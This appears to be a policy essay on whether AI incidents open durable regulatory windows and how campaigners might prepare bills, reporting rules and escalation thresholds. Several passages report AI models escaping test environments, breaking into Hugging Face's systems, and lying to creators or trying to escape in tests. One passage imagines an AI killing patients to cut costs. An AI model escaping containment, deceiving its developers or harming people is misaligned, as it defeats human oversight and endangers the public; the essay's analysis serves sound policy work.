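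Chernobyl supports this view, since after it governments accepted treaties they had rejected after Three Mile Island. But support for AI rules was already high before the incidents of 2026. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found more support among people who thought the risk was high. In a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, 68 per cent of likely American voters backed a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator exists. If most voters already agree, a disaster would have to change policy by making them care enough to base their vote on the issue, or by making politicians afraid to block a bill.

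AI companies seem to think a larger incident might open a durable window. Axios reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a political revolt after a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026), many insiders expected such an event within six to twelve months, and the companies wanted to shape the legislation that leaders would turn to afterwards.

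### Why sceptics doubt it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should halt the development of more powerful AI. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that any disaster people survive will almost certainly involve an AI far weaker than the superintelligence they fear, so people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

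Companies already argue that AI-enabled attacks are a reason to use more AI for defence. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its model Claude to run a largely automated hacking campaign, and said that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. That may well be true, but it means some people can see a cyberattack as evidence for restricting AI while others see it as evidence for buying more.

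Yudkowsky and Soares think that a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. They cite as precedent the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks gave them an excuse. The example supports the view that prepared groups gain from crises, but it is an uncomfortable model to follow because Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people recognise a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. Elmore imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story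 are debating whether the patients should have been kept alive.

In a comment quoted under the post, the writer Gwern says that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. Reactions to the Hugging Face breach support this. Theo Bearman, an AI policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, called the breach "a quintessential warning shot", while some of the industry's critics saw an ordinary security lapse.

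Elmore's theory is harder to test than it looks. Elmore counts ChatGPT as a successful warning because almost everyone already believed computers could not talk like that. But few of the people it surprised had a theory of AI risk. If a vague expectation about computers is enough for prior understanding, then anyone who reacts to an event counts as having understood it beforehand, and no event could disprove the theory. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that prior understanding affects which remedy people ask for more than it affects whether they are alarmed.

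In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) noted that governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19 killed millions. Soares therefore saw little hope for AI, a harder case because it has an enormous industry behind it, whereas only a small number of researchers wanted to do gain-of-function work. Commenters replied that the pandemic was a single case and that governments had acted strongly on other threats, including terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

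The evidence has also changed since 2022, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, it covers only some research, and a later president can revoke it. So Soares was right that governments would not agree on a ban, but he was too quick to conclude that nothing would happen.

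Two further objections concern timing. One is that the first unmistakable incident may come when it is already too late to recover, for example if an AI has copied itself beyond anyone's control. This is a good reason not to wait for a warning, but it has little bearing on the effect of a warning that comes in time. The other is that a severe incident could leave governments too burdened to deal with its cause. If the incident were a pandemic, it would take up ministers' time for a year or more while AI companies, whose staff can work from home, carried on. COVID-19 partly supports this objection, because governments responded to the emergency extraordinarily fast but acted much more slowly to prevent the next one.

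### Whether a disaster is needed

Some campaigners think all of this relies on the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait after an oil spill or a plane crash because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI that escaped human control could kill them along with everyone else. Once politicians understand this, they argue, they will treat AI like a possible war. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

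People have sometimes acted on a threat before it caused a disaster. Soares's critics mentioned the repair of the Y2K bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons from 1991. But the Y2K bug had a known solution and a fixed deadline, and nobody made money from leaving it in place.

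The nuclear comparison is weaker than it seems. Governments that understood the bomb early raced to build it, and the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control in 1946. People who fear for their lives may show restraint or try to get the weapon first.

Opinion has moved without a disaster. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) reported that several chief executives feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, so it is an example of people reacting to a harmless incident rather than to arguments alone.

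A common reply is that most people change such beliefs because of vivid events and learn little from abstract predictions. The event may not have to be real. In 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, although the change of leadership in Moscow was a much more important cause. Real events are also less reliable than people who make this reply assume. Mass shootings are extremely vivid, but Chen and Kappelman found that a shooting in a legislator's district did not, on average, change that legislator's votes.

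A disaster is therefore probably not necessary for lasting AI rules, and would not be enough by itself. Its effect would depend on several factors that vary between incidents.

### Blame and borders

For an incident to open a policy window, the public has to connect the harm with AI, and then with the part of AI that a law could change. These connections would be hard to make in a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with help from a chatbot might look no different from any other. The best evidence could be the chatbot company's records, if it had kept them.

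Even for hacking, the authorities often depend on the companies to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told EU regulators about the Australian breach. LawAI thinks unclear reporting rules may be part of the reason.

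A cyberattack on infrastructure would be easier to notice, but governments might respond by regulating the victims. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. That order and a later one requiring better defences were each due to expire after a year, but the agency has repeatedly renewed them. The window was durable, but the new duties fell on pipeline companies. After an AI-assisted attack on a water system, legislators could easily impose similar duties on water companies and none on AI developers.

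The harm Chernobyl caused across borders helped produce treaties, and software crosses borders more easily than fallout. A large AI incident would give dozens of countries without a leading AI company a reason to demand binding rules. These countries could restrict what companies sell in their markets, as the EU can, but they could not decide how anyone trains models in California or Beijing. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, or an American model shut down Chinese ones, many people would see an attack rather than a shared accident.

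### Repeated small incidents

A series of small incidents may raise concern or dull it. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests. The response was, in their words, "a collective shrug", and each attempt makes the next one less newsworthy.

By contrast, scandals over medical experiments were eventually followed by lasting national rules. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists three American cases. In 1964, the public learned that doctors had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings and more hospitals set up review committees, but no national law followed. In 1971, news broke that researchers had deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis. The following year, the press revealed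 that researchers had left hundreds of Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and review boards still have to approve federally funded research on people.

Those scandals had the same cause and pointed to the same remedy, consent and independent review. AI incidents are more varied. In IAPP's *AI risks are here*, Gill Whitehead of Oxford says society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and expects more incidents to bring more regulation. That seems right, but a law against harmful chatbots for teenagers wouldn't stop an AI agent from hacking into a hospital. Small incidents seem most likely to have a cumulative effect if people see them as examples of the same problem.

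### Sputnik and the race

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but many Americans concluded that a country able to put a satellite into orbit could put a nuclear warhead on an American city. Within a year, the United States created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into science, mathematics and language teaching. The National Science Foundation's budget roughly tripled. Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted such a law for years, and after Sputnik they could present it as a defence measure.

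Sputnik opened one of the most durable policy windows on record, since the two agencies created in response, NASA and DARPA, still exist. It also sped up the race with the Soviet Union. An AI incident could likewise speed up the AI race if people concluded from it mainly that a rival was ahead. GZERO Media attributes the White House's reluctance to regulate AI to its wish to stay ahead of China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when every country reasons this way, they all end up less safe.

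Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot alone would not slow such a race. In its simplest form, two rivals can deploy an AI worth *V* to whoever is first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, both sides lose *D*. The expected results are:

- deploying first: π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*
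- waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π) × *D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and each side does better by deploying whenever π × *V* is greater than *I*. If *V* is 20, *I* is 8, π is 0.8 and *D* is 100, deploying gives −12 and waiting gives −20, so both sides race even though both expect a net loss. If a warning shot raises their estimate of *D* to 200, the results become −32 and −40, and they still race. If each side thinks its own AI is safer than the other's, a larger *D* makes it hurry more.

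A law can change this. Suppose it makes the side that deploys an unsafe AI, and only that side, pay a further 100. With *D* back at 100, deploying now gives −32, which is worse than waiting. Tan therefore concludes that a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to lead to such liability or to an agreement to share the winner's gains.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rival always goes ahead, so waiting can't prevent the disaster. If a treaty or a regulator could hold back both sides, waiting would prevent it, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the period before a race begins and find that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm is large enough. The second assumption is that the warning changes beliefs about how bad a failure would be but not how likely it is. If an incident lowered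 both sides' estimate of π to 0.3, deploying would give −72 and waiting −70, so both would hold back. A disaster that shows that developers can't control their product may therefore slow them more than one that only shows how much damage it can do.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows that a shock can bring rivals to an agreement. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their governments. They had also signed a treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they had been negotiating for several years, but both kept building warheads.

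### Rules that go out of date

AI may also change faster than a legislature can respond. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's claim that the length of tasks its models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. At that rate, models would by then handle tasks about 23 times as long as they could when the act passed.

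Some rules would become outdated faster than others. A law that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power becomes weaker as developers learn to build equally capable models with less, and one that lists forbidden abilities will miss any that nobody foresaw. A duty to report serious incidents should stay useful longer if "serious incident" is defined broadly. Legislators can also let an agency update the details, which makes a rule more likely to remain useful but gives officials more power that they could misuse.

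### Which AI measures would last

If AI follows the pattern of earlier crises, the measures most likely to last are those that give somebody continuing work, income or protection.

| Measure | Likely defenders | Main threat to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency set up by law | Staff, legislators who oversee it | Budget cuts |
| Compulsory audits | Audit firms | Lobbying by developers |
| Licences | Companies that already hold one | New competitors |
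| Liability and insurance | Insurers, victims' lawyers | Caps on damages |
| Voluntary early access to models | Security officials | A company or president withdraws |
| Pause on development | Campaigners | Developers, investors, fear of rivals |

A large AI company might fight a licensing requirement before it became law but defend it ten years later, because the requirement would burden smaller competitors more. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up that earns $10 million would have to close.

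*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars look to nuclear liability laws as a precedent for AI. These laws make a plant's operator responsible for any accident, limit the amount it has to pay and require insurance. The American version, the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, was meant to be temporary, but Congress has kept extending it, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years, partly because the industry likes the limit. A limit that helps such a law last would also weaken the deterrent in Tan's model.

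Voluntary arrangements are easier to lose. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) says the White House's framework for reviewing new models can give the government up to 30 days of early access, but the framework depends on companies' willingness to take part. A pause would be even harder to keep. Its costs would fall on a few rich companies that know exactly what they are losing, and the danger would seem smaller with each month that passed without an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that they had paused some development over safety concerns, and both resumed after adding safeguards. A pause written into law could last longer if a president or one chamber of Congress refused to repeal it.

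Officials have been writing about the same measures that have the most natural defenders. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by American state committees, found that industry had a disproportionate voice in the reports and that they hardly mentioned the possibility of slowing or refusing AI. So if a serious AI cyberattack came in 2027, the most likely lasting results would be reporting duties, audits and stricter security rules for banks and utilities. A lasting limit on how powerful AI may become is possible, but it would probably take an incident that people blamed on loss of control, and some assurance that China was bound too.

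### Lasting powers that do harm

A durable measure can also be a mistake. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease, which spread to people in Britain in the 1990s, as one cause of European opposition to genetically modified crops. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it made people distrust food regulators. EU governments stopped approving new modified crops in the late 1990s. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow almost no modified crops. A cyberattack could similarly lead to lasting limits on medical AI that had no part in it.

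Powers that let the government punish or take over AI companies are more worrying, and its recent actions against Anthropic required neither a disaster nor a new law. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a threat to the national security supply chain. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says they did so because Anthropic would not let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for certain autonomous weapons. GZERO Media reports that many people saw the move as retribution. According to AInauten's summary of a newspaper column by Russell, the White House restricted foreigners' access to some Anthropic models on security grounds in June, and the company then shut those models down entirely.

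After a disaster, a president could probably get much more power over AI. A power to halt dangerous models could stop a reckless company, but a president could also use it to threaten a company that refused to help spy on political opponents. Congress might require companies to search every conversation for signs of terrorism and then keep the requirement for decades, as it kept most of the Patriot Act. A president who declared a national emergency over AI could keep renewing it.

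Control of AI may also be harder to take back than earlier emergency powers such as rationing, which did not help ministers watch their critics or win elections. A government with sole access to the most capable models could use them for surveillance, propaganda and policing, and so weaken the legislators, courts and journalists who would otherwise press it to give up control.

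## How to prepare for a policy window

Campaigners can decide how much to prepare for a crisis, even though they can't choose when it comes. Preparing takes time and money and can backfire, so it helps to estimate first what it might achieve.

### What preparation is worth

A simple formula for the value of preparing is *w* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *d*. Here *w* is the chance that a policy window opens, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances with and without preparation that a good measure passes during it, and *d* is the chance that the measure lasts.

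Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group sees a 60 per cent chance of a window for AI legislation in the next five years. During the window, a good measure has a 10 per cent chance of passing without preparation and a 25 per cent chance with it. Once passed, it has a 40 per cent chance of lasting. Preparing then raises the chance of a lasting good measure by 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.10) × 0.4 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, which is about one extra success for every 28 such efforts. At those odds, paying two people to draft a bill might easily be worthwhile, but spending a whole movement's budget on a campaign might not be.

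Because the formula multiplies its parts, doubling any of them doubles the result. Doubling the chance that a law lasts, from 40 to 80 per cent, is worth as much as doubling the effect of preparation on its passage.

Preparation may also help a bad measure pass. A group might persuade legislators that the government needs power over AI, and the legislators might then pass a version that lets a president punish disfavoured companies. Suppose preparation raises the chance of such a law from 20 to 25 per cent, the law has a 60 per cent chance of lasting, and it does as much harm as the good measure does good. The expected loss is 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.20) × 0.6 = 0.018, which halves the value of preparing. If the bad law does twice as much harm, preparing has no net value.

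The same effort might also bring change without a crisis. Suppose five years of steady lobbying would raise the chance of an ordinary law from 5 to 12 per cent, and such a law has a 60 per cent chance of lasting because legislators had time to write it well. The expected gain is (0.12 − 0.05) × 0.6 = 0.042, which is more than the gain from preparing. But a draft bill is also useful when no window opens. If it raises the chance of an ordinary law by 3 percentage points in those 40 per cent of cases, this adds 0.4 × 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.007, which makes preparing slightly better than lobbying. Because these guesses are so rough, the formula is more useful for finding the assumption that determines the result than for ranking two close options.

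### Bills, allies and investigators

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties. They suggest settling a treaty's scope and main duties in advance and writing the rest as modules that governments can choose to fit the crisis. Their example is an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The draft was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. AI is a harder case, because the Kigali draft could build on the Montreal Protocol, which already had members, staff and a fund.

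It makes sense to draft a weak and a strong version of a national law. The weak bill might require companies to report incidents, keep records and admit outside investigators. The strong one might add binding rules for isolating dangerous tests and a power to halt a model. If support is limited, sponsors can pass the weak bill instead of splitting their votes between rival strong ones. However, opponents may present the weak bill as a complete solution, and the window may close because people think the problem is fixed. Sponsors can reduce this risk by requiring a public review after two years, which would give them another chance to strengthen the law.

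Drafters also need to check the order in which a bill's parts take effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal law could displace state AI laws at once, while the evaluation methods and certified assessors meant to replace them would take years to develop. A bill drafted in advance could avoid this gap by leaving state rules in force until the federal ones are working.

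Allies also need to settle their differences beforehand. The Senate talks of September 2026 stalled partly over state laws and the strength of federal powers. A coalition might write down which provisions each member would give up and in what order. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo on the online forum LessWrong, tells every AI policy organisation to keep a list of specific tasks for its one to three most likely crises. It also stresses getting to know officials' staff and the people who work for them. Its author heard that planning inspired by the memo helped some people respond to the Hugging Face breach, though this evidence is second-hand. Public communication may need more work, as gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* finds very little on how AI safety advocates should communicate once a crisis opens a window.

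Investigators need public trust before a crisis. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. After COVID-19 appeared, disputes about its origin and about the experts themselves made cooperation harder. Wilkinson and colleagues would therefore give government AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. But an institute that tested a model before release might later have to investigate its own mistake. The United States keeps its air accident investigators separate from its aviation regulator for a similar reason.

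### Reporting causes quickly

An investigation can influence a law only if its findings arrive while legislators are still writing it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that OpenAI revealed its models' role five days later. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a longer delay in the Australian case, where OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then wrote to a public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner.

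No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the final version of the White House's framework for advanced AI had no process for public incident reporting either. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. But the shorter deadline will apply only to incidents that meet a definition almost the same as California's, and Fischer and Presta write that no break-in has clearly met it.

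*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes seven proposals. They might work as follows in a case like the Hugging Face breach.

| Proposal | Likely effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | Low damage is no excuse for silence | Trivial reports may bury serious ones |
| Cover training, tests and internal use | An escape from a test counts | Companies must disclose unreleased models |
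| Require independent investigations | Outsiders can examine the cause | Few experts have no ties to the companies |
| Make agents easier to identify | Victims learn whose agent it was | Criminals may remove the identification |
| Specify which data to keep | Investigators can reconstruct events | Records may contain private information |
| Try legal protection for early, candid reports | Companies have less reason to delay | Protection may shelter negligence |
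| Check repairs and share lessons | Other developers can fix the same fault | Details may help attackers |

A reporting plan can quickly become outdated. The second proposal, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), dealt with AI systems after deployment, so it would probably have missed most of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests.

People disagree about whether near-miss reports should be compulsory. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one advocate who would require reports of deaths and other severe events but leave near misses voluntary. Voluntary reporting works fairly well in aviation, where pilots can get some protection from penalties by reporting their own mistakes. An AI company has less to gain from revealing an embarrassing failure that nobody else has noticed. A reasonable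 compromise would be to require reports of a few kinds of near miss, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and keep the rest voluntary.

Outside investigations can be fast. The independent evaluator METR published its findings on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and before the Senate talks began to stall. But GovAI notes that such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. An AI law could copy international aviation rules, which call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a fuller one later. Legislators would get the basic facts in time, and investigators would not have to guess at the rest.

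### When to escalate

Governments also need to agree on which reports call for action. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did its developer lose control?
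4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents?
5. Has it done severe or catastrophic harm, level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Will irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A yes to the third question means immediate escalation, even if nobody has shown harm yet. Gomez and colleagues take this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. Severe harm that needs international containment also leads to escalation. Less severe incidents that matter to other countries, and informative near misses, lead to an alert.

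Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the five involved Grok, a chatbot whose users, at the peak, were making about 6,700 sexual images per hour of people who had not consented. Assessing each image separately might have revealed only moderate harm, but the procedure's fourth question groups related cases. European financial rules already require banks to group computer failures that share a cause.

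This trial is useful but not a strong test, because the people who designed the procedure also judged the results. The Grok case did not reach level 4 on their written scale in any single category of harm, so its escalation seems to have depended on judgement about the combined harm.

The Hugging Face breach happened after the procedure was written, and the response the procedure would have required depends on how it defines loss of control. If an agent that leaves its test environment is out of its developer's control, the breach would have triggered immediate escalation, as would the similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which people can no longer prevent or limit what the system does. By that definition, an agent that OpenAI could still switch off might justify only an alert. Governments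 that don't settle the definition beforehand will have to argue about it during the crisis.

Very sensitive triggers can raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents in a year need an international response. A trigger that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 will raise about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. Officials may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Waiting for confirmed harm reduces false alarms, but a developer that detects the theft of a model's weights may never learn what the thief does with them.

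Thresholds also have to be usable under pressure. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for a threshold that depends on whether an incident infringed laws protecting fundamental rights, which a developer can't easily tell from its data. California's numerical thresholds are clear but miss moderate harm. European financial rules use lower numbers, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest testing thresholds on real cases in advance to find the ones people can't apply in time.

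Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If any such harm triggered escalation, escalation would be constant. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate and responding to unusual rises, as banks do with fraud. That requires companies to count the same things in the same way. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria, could provide a starting point.

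### Cairney's advice and its limits

*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) draws practical advice from a large body of research on Kingdon's framework. Successful entrepreneurs tell a persuasive story about the problem, have a workable solution ready and adapt to the kind of window they face. More evidence can't replace this work, because it can reduce uncertainty about the facts but people may still understand the problem in different ways. For example, a complete log of what OpenAI's agents did would not settle whether the main problem was poor security or loss of control.

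Cairney compares policy entrepreneurs in national politics to surfers waiting for a big wave. In a smaller setting, they can be more like Poseidon, who moved the sea. For example, a mayor of London could both argue for a congestion charge and decide to adopt it. A small AI group may therefore achieve more in a state legislature than in Congress, though California is too large to count as a small setting. Cairney also cites Canadian research that found elections to be the most frequent source of policy windows, so planning for an election may make more sense than planning for a random disaster.

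Some common advice works less often than it seems to. Campaigners can look for a more sympathetic institution, as when they presented a Scottish smoking ban as a public health matter, which the Scottish Parliament could decide. Cairney first thought this might be one of many such shifts but found no other in the next ten years. Copying a law from abroad can save time, but countries that accepted the same tobacco treaty carried it out very unevenly.

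The larger weakness is that the advice, like much of the research on Kingdon's framework, comes mostly from successful cases. The same habits would help someone promote a harmful law.

### What should be permanent

Drafting a law before a crisis leaves time to decide which parts should expire. Suppose a limit on AI has a 60 per cent chance of still being useful in five years, when it would do 10 units of good. Otherwise it would do 10 units of harm. If the limit is permanent, legislators always keep it when it is useful but repeal it only 20 per cent of the time when it is harmful, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.8. With a sunset clause, they renew a useful limit 70 per cent of the time and a harmful one 30 per cent, so the expected value is slightly higher, at 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.

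If the limit has an 80 per cent chance of staying useful, permanence is the better choice, by 6.4 to 5. Judging by these numbers, which are also invented, expiry seems to suit rules that depend on an uncertain forecast.

One option is therefore to make the agency and its information powers permanent, and let specific limits expire or adjust. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly argue that governments should avoid rigid rules for now but start building expert regulators, because hiring staff and setting up secure testing takes years. As a warning, they cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also recommend definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

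A permanent agency may outlive its purpose or come to protect the companies it oversees. It may also be less independent than its sponsors hope. A reader replying to Bullock (2026) pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If the same applied to an AI agency, a president could use it to help friendly companies and harass others.

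Permanent powers to collect information can be dangerous even though they don't stop anyone from building anything. The US government used one information power, section 215 of the Patriot Act, to collect phone records in bulk. An AI law could limit the danger by covering developers' tests and incidents and excluding users' conversations. Even then, a government database about the most capable models would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

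Expiring limits have the opposite fault, because they could lapse through deadlock just as models became more dangerous. AI companies would know the expiry date, save their lobbying for it, and only have to prevent an agreement to renew. Or legislators might renew the limits without much thought, as they often did with anti-terrorism laws.

Adjustable limits avoid a sudden lapse, but they move decisions from elected legislators to officials, whom companies can lobby with less publicity. A legislature could let an agency change a limit within a stated range and require a vote for anything beyond it.

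The arrangement can also be reversed. A duty to isolate dangerous tests could be permanent because it depends little on forecasts, while an untried licensing office might warrant a five-year trial.

### Objections to preparing

Plans go out of date, especially in AI. The LessWrong memo recommends updating them twice a year and says people will probably predict the wrong crisis. Numerical thresholds go out of date fastest, while allies, trusted investigators and an agreement about who decides should stay useful longer. If a group acts on its plan too early, treating a minor incident as the great crisis, officials may ignore the group and its allies the next time.

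Preparation can also take effort away from steady work, and some readers of the memo replied that campaigners should be pushing for policies now. The conflict is smaller when the window has a known date, because the same work can be both crisis preparation and ordinary lobbying. For example, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advises people to prepare for the period right after the 2026 midterms and pass something before the next primaries.

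A more serious worry is that haste produces bad law. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* gives the example of a government that restricts the release of AI models but lets companies keep training more powerful ones. Its readers disagreed about whether this would be harmful, with one arguing that it would reduce investment and slow development, and another that it would hide what the companies were doing. That argument is better had before a disaster than in the week after it. An article in Lawfare adds that a government with no capacity to respond may have to choose between a crackdown and accepting whatever a new model does.

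Preparing early doesn't answer Naomi Klein's objection that organised groups use crises to avoid consent, because a bill written in secret is no more democratic for having taken three years instead of three days. Publishing the draft gives critics time to find its faults, but it also gives opponents time to organise. Suppose preparation raises the good measure's chance of passing by 10 percentage points if the draft is published, instead of 15 if it is kept secret. The first term of the earlier calculation then falls from 0.036 to 0.024. But if critics also stop preparation from helping the bad version, the loss of 0.018 disappears, and publishing is worth 0.024, compared with 0.018 for secrecy.

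Consent matters between countries too. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the 2008 crisis affected poorer countries, but they had little influence over the financial rules that followed. Governments drafting an AI treaty could include such countries before a crisis, while there is still time to listen to them.

### Preparing for a disaster without hoping for one

Campaigners can prepare for a crisis without wanting one, as fire brigades do for fires, and Wilkinson and colleagues make clear that they do not consider crises desirable. But a disaster could give campaigners the law they want, which may tempt them to exaggerate small incidents or neglect work that would prevent large ones.

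The formula can encourage this mistake because its result rises with the chance of a window, and it counts the benefit of a law but not the harm of the disaster. Suppose a lasting good measure is worth 100 units. Even with preparation, a crisis has only a 0.25 × 0.4 = 10 per cent chance of producing one, so the expected benefit is 10 units. A disaster that does more than 10 units of harm leaves the world worse off on average, even without counting the bad laws it might produce. Many people would reject the trade however large the benefit, because the victims never agreed to it.

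A researcher who finds a flaw that would let a model escape its test environment should tell the developer at once, even though this may prevent an incident that would have led to a new law. Someone who keeps quiet until the flaw causes a disaster has contributed to it.
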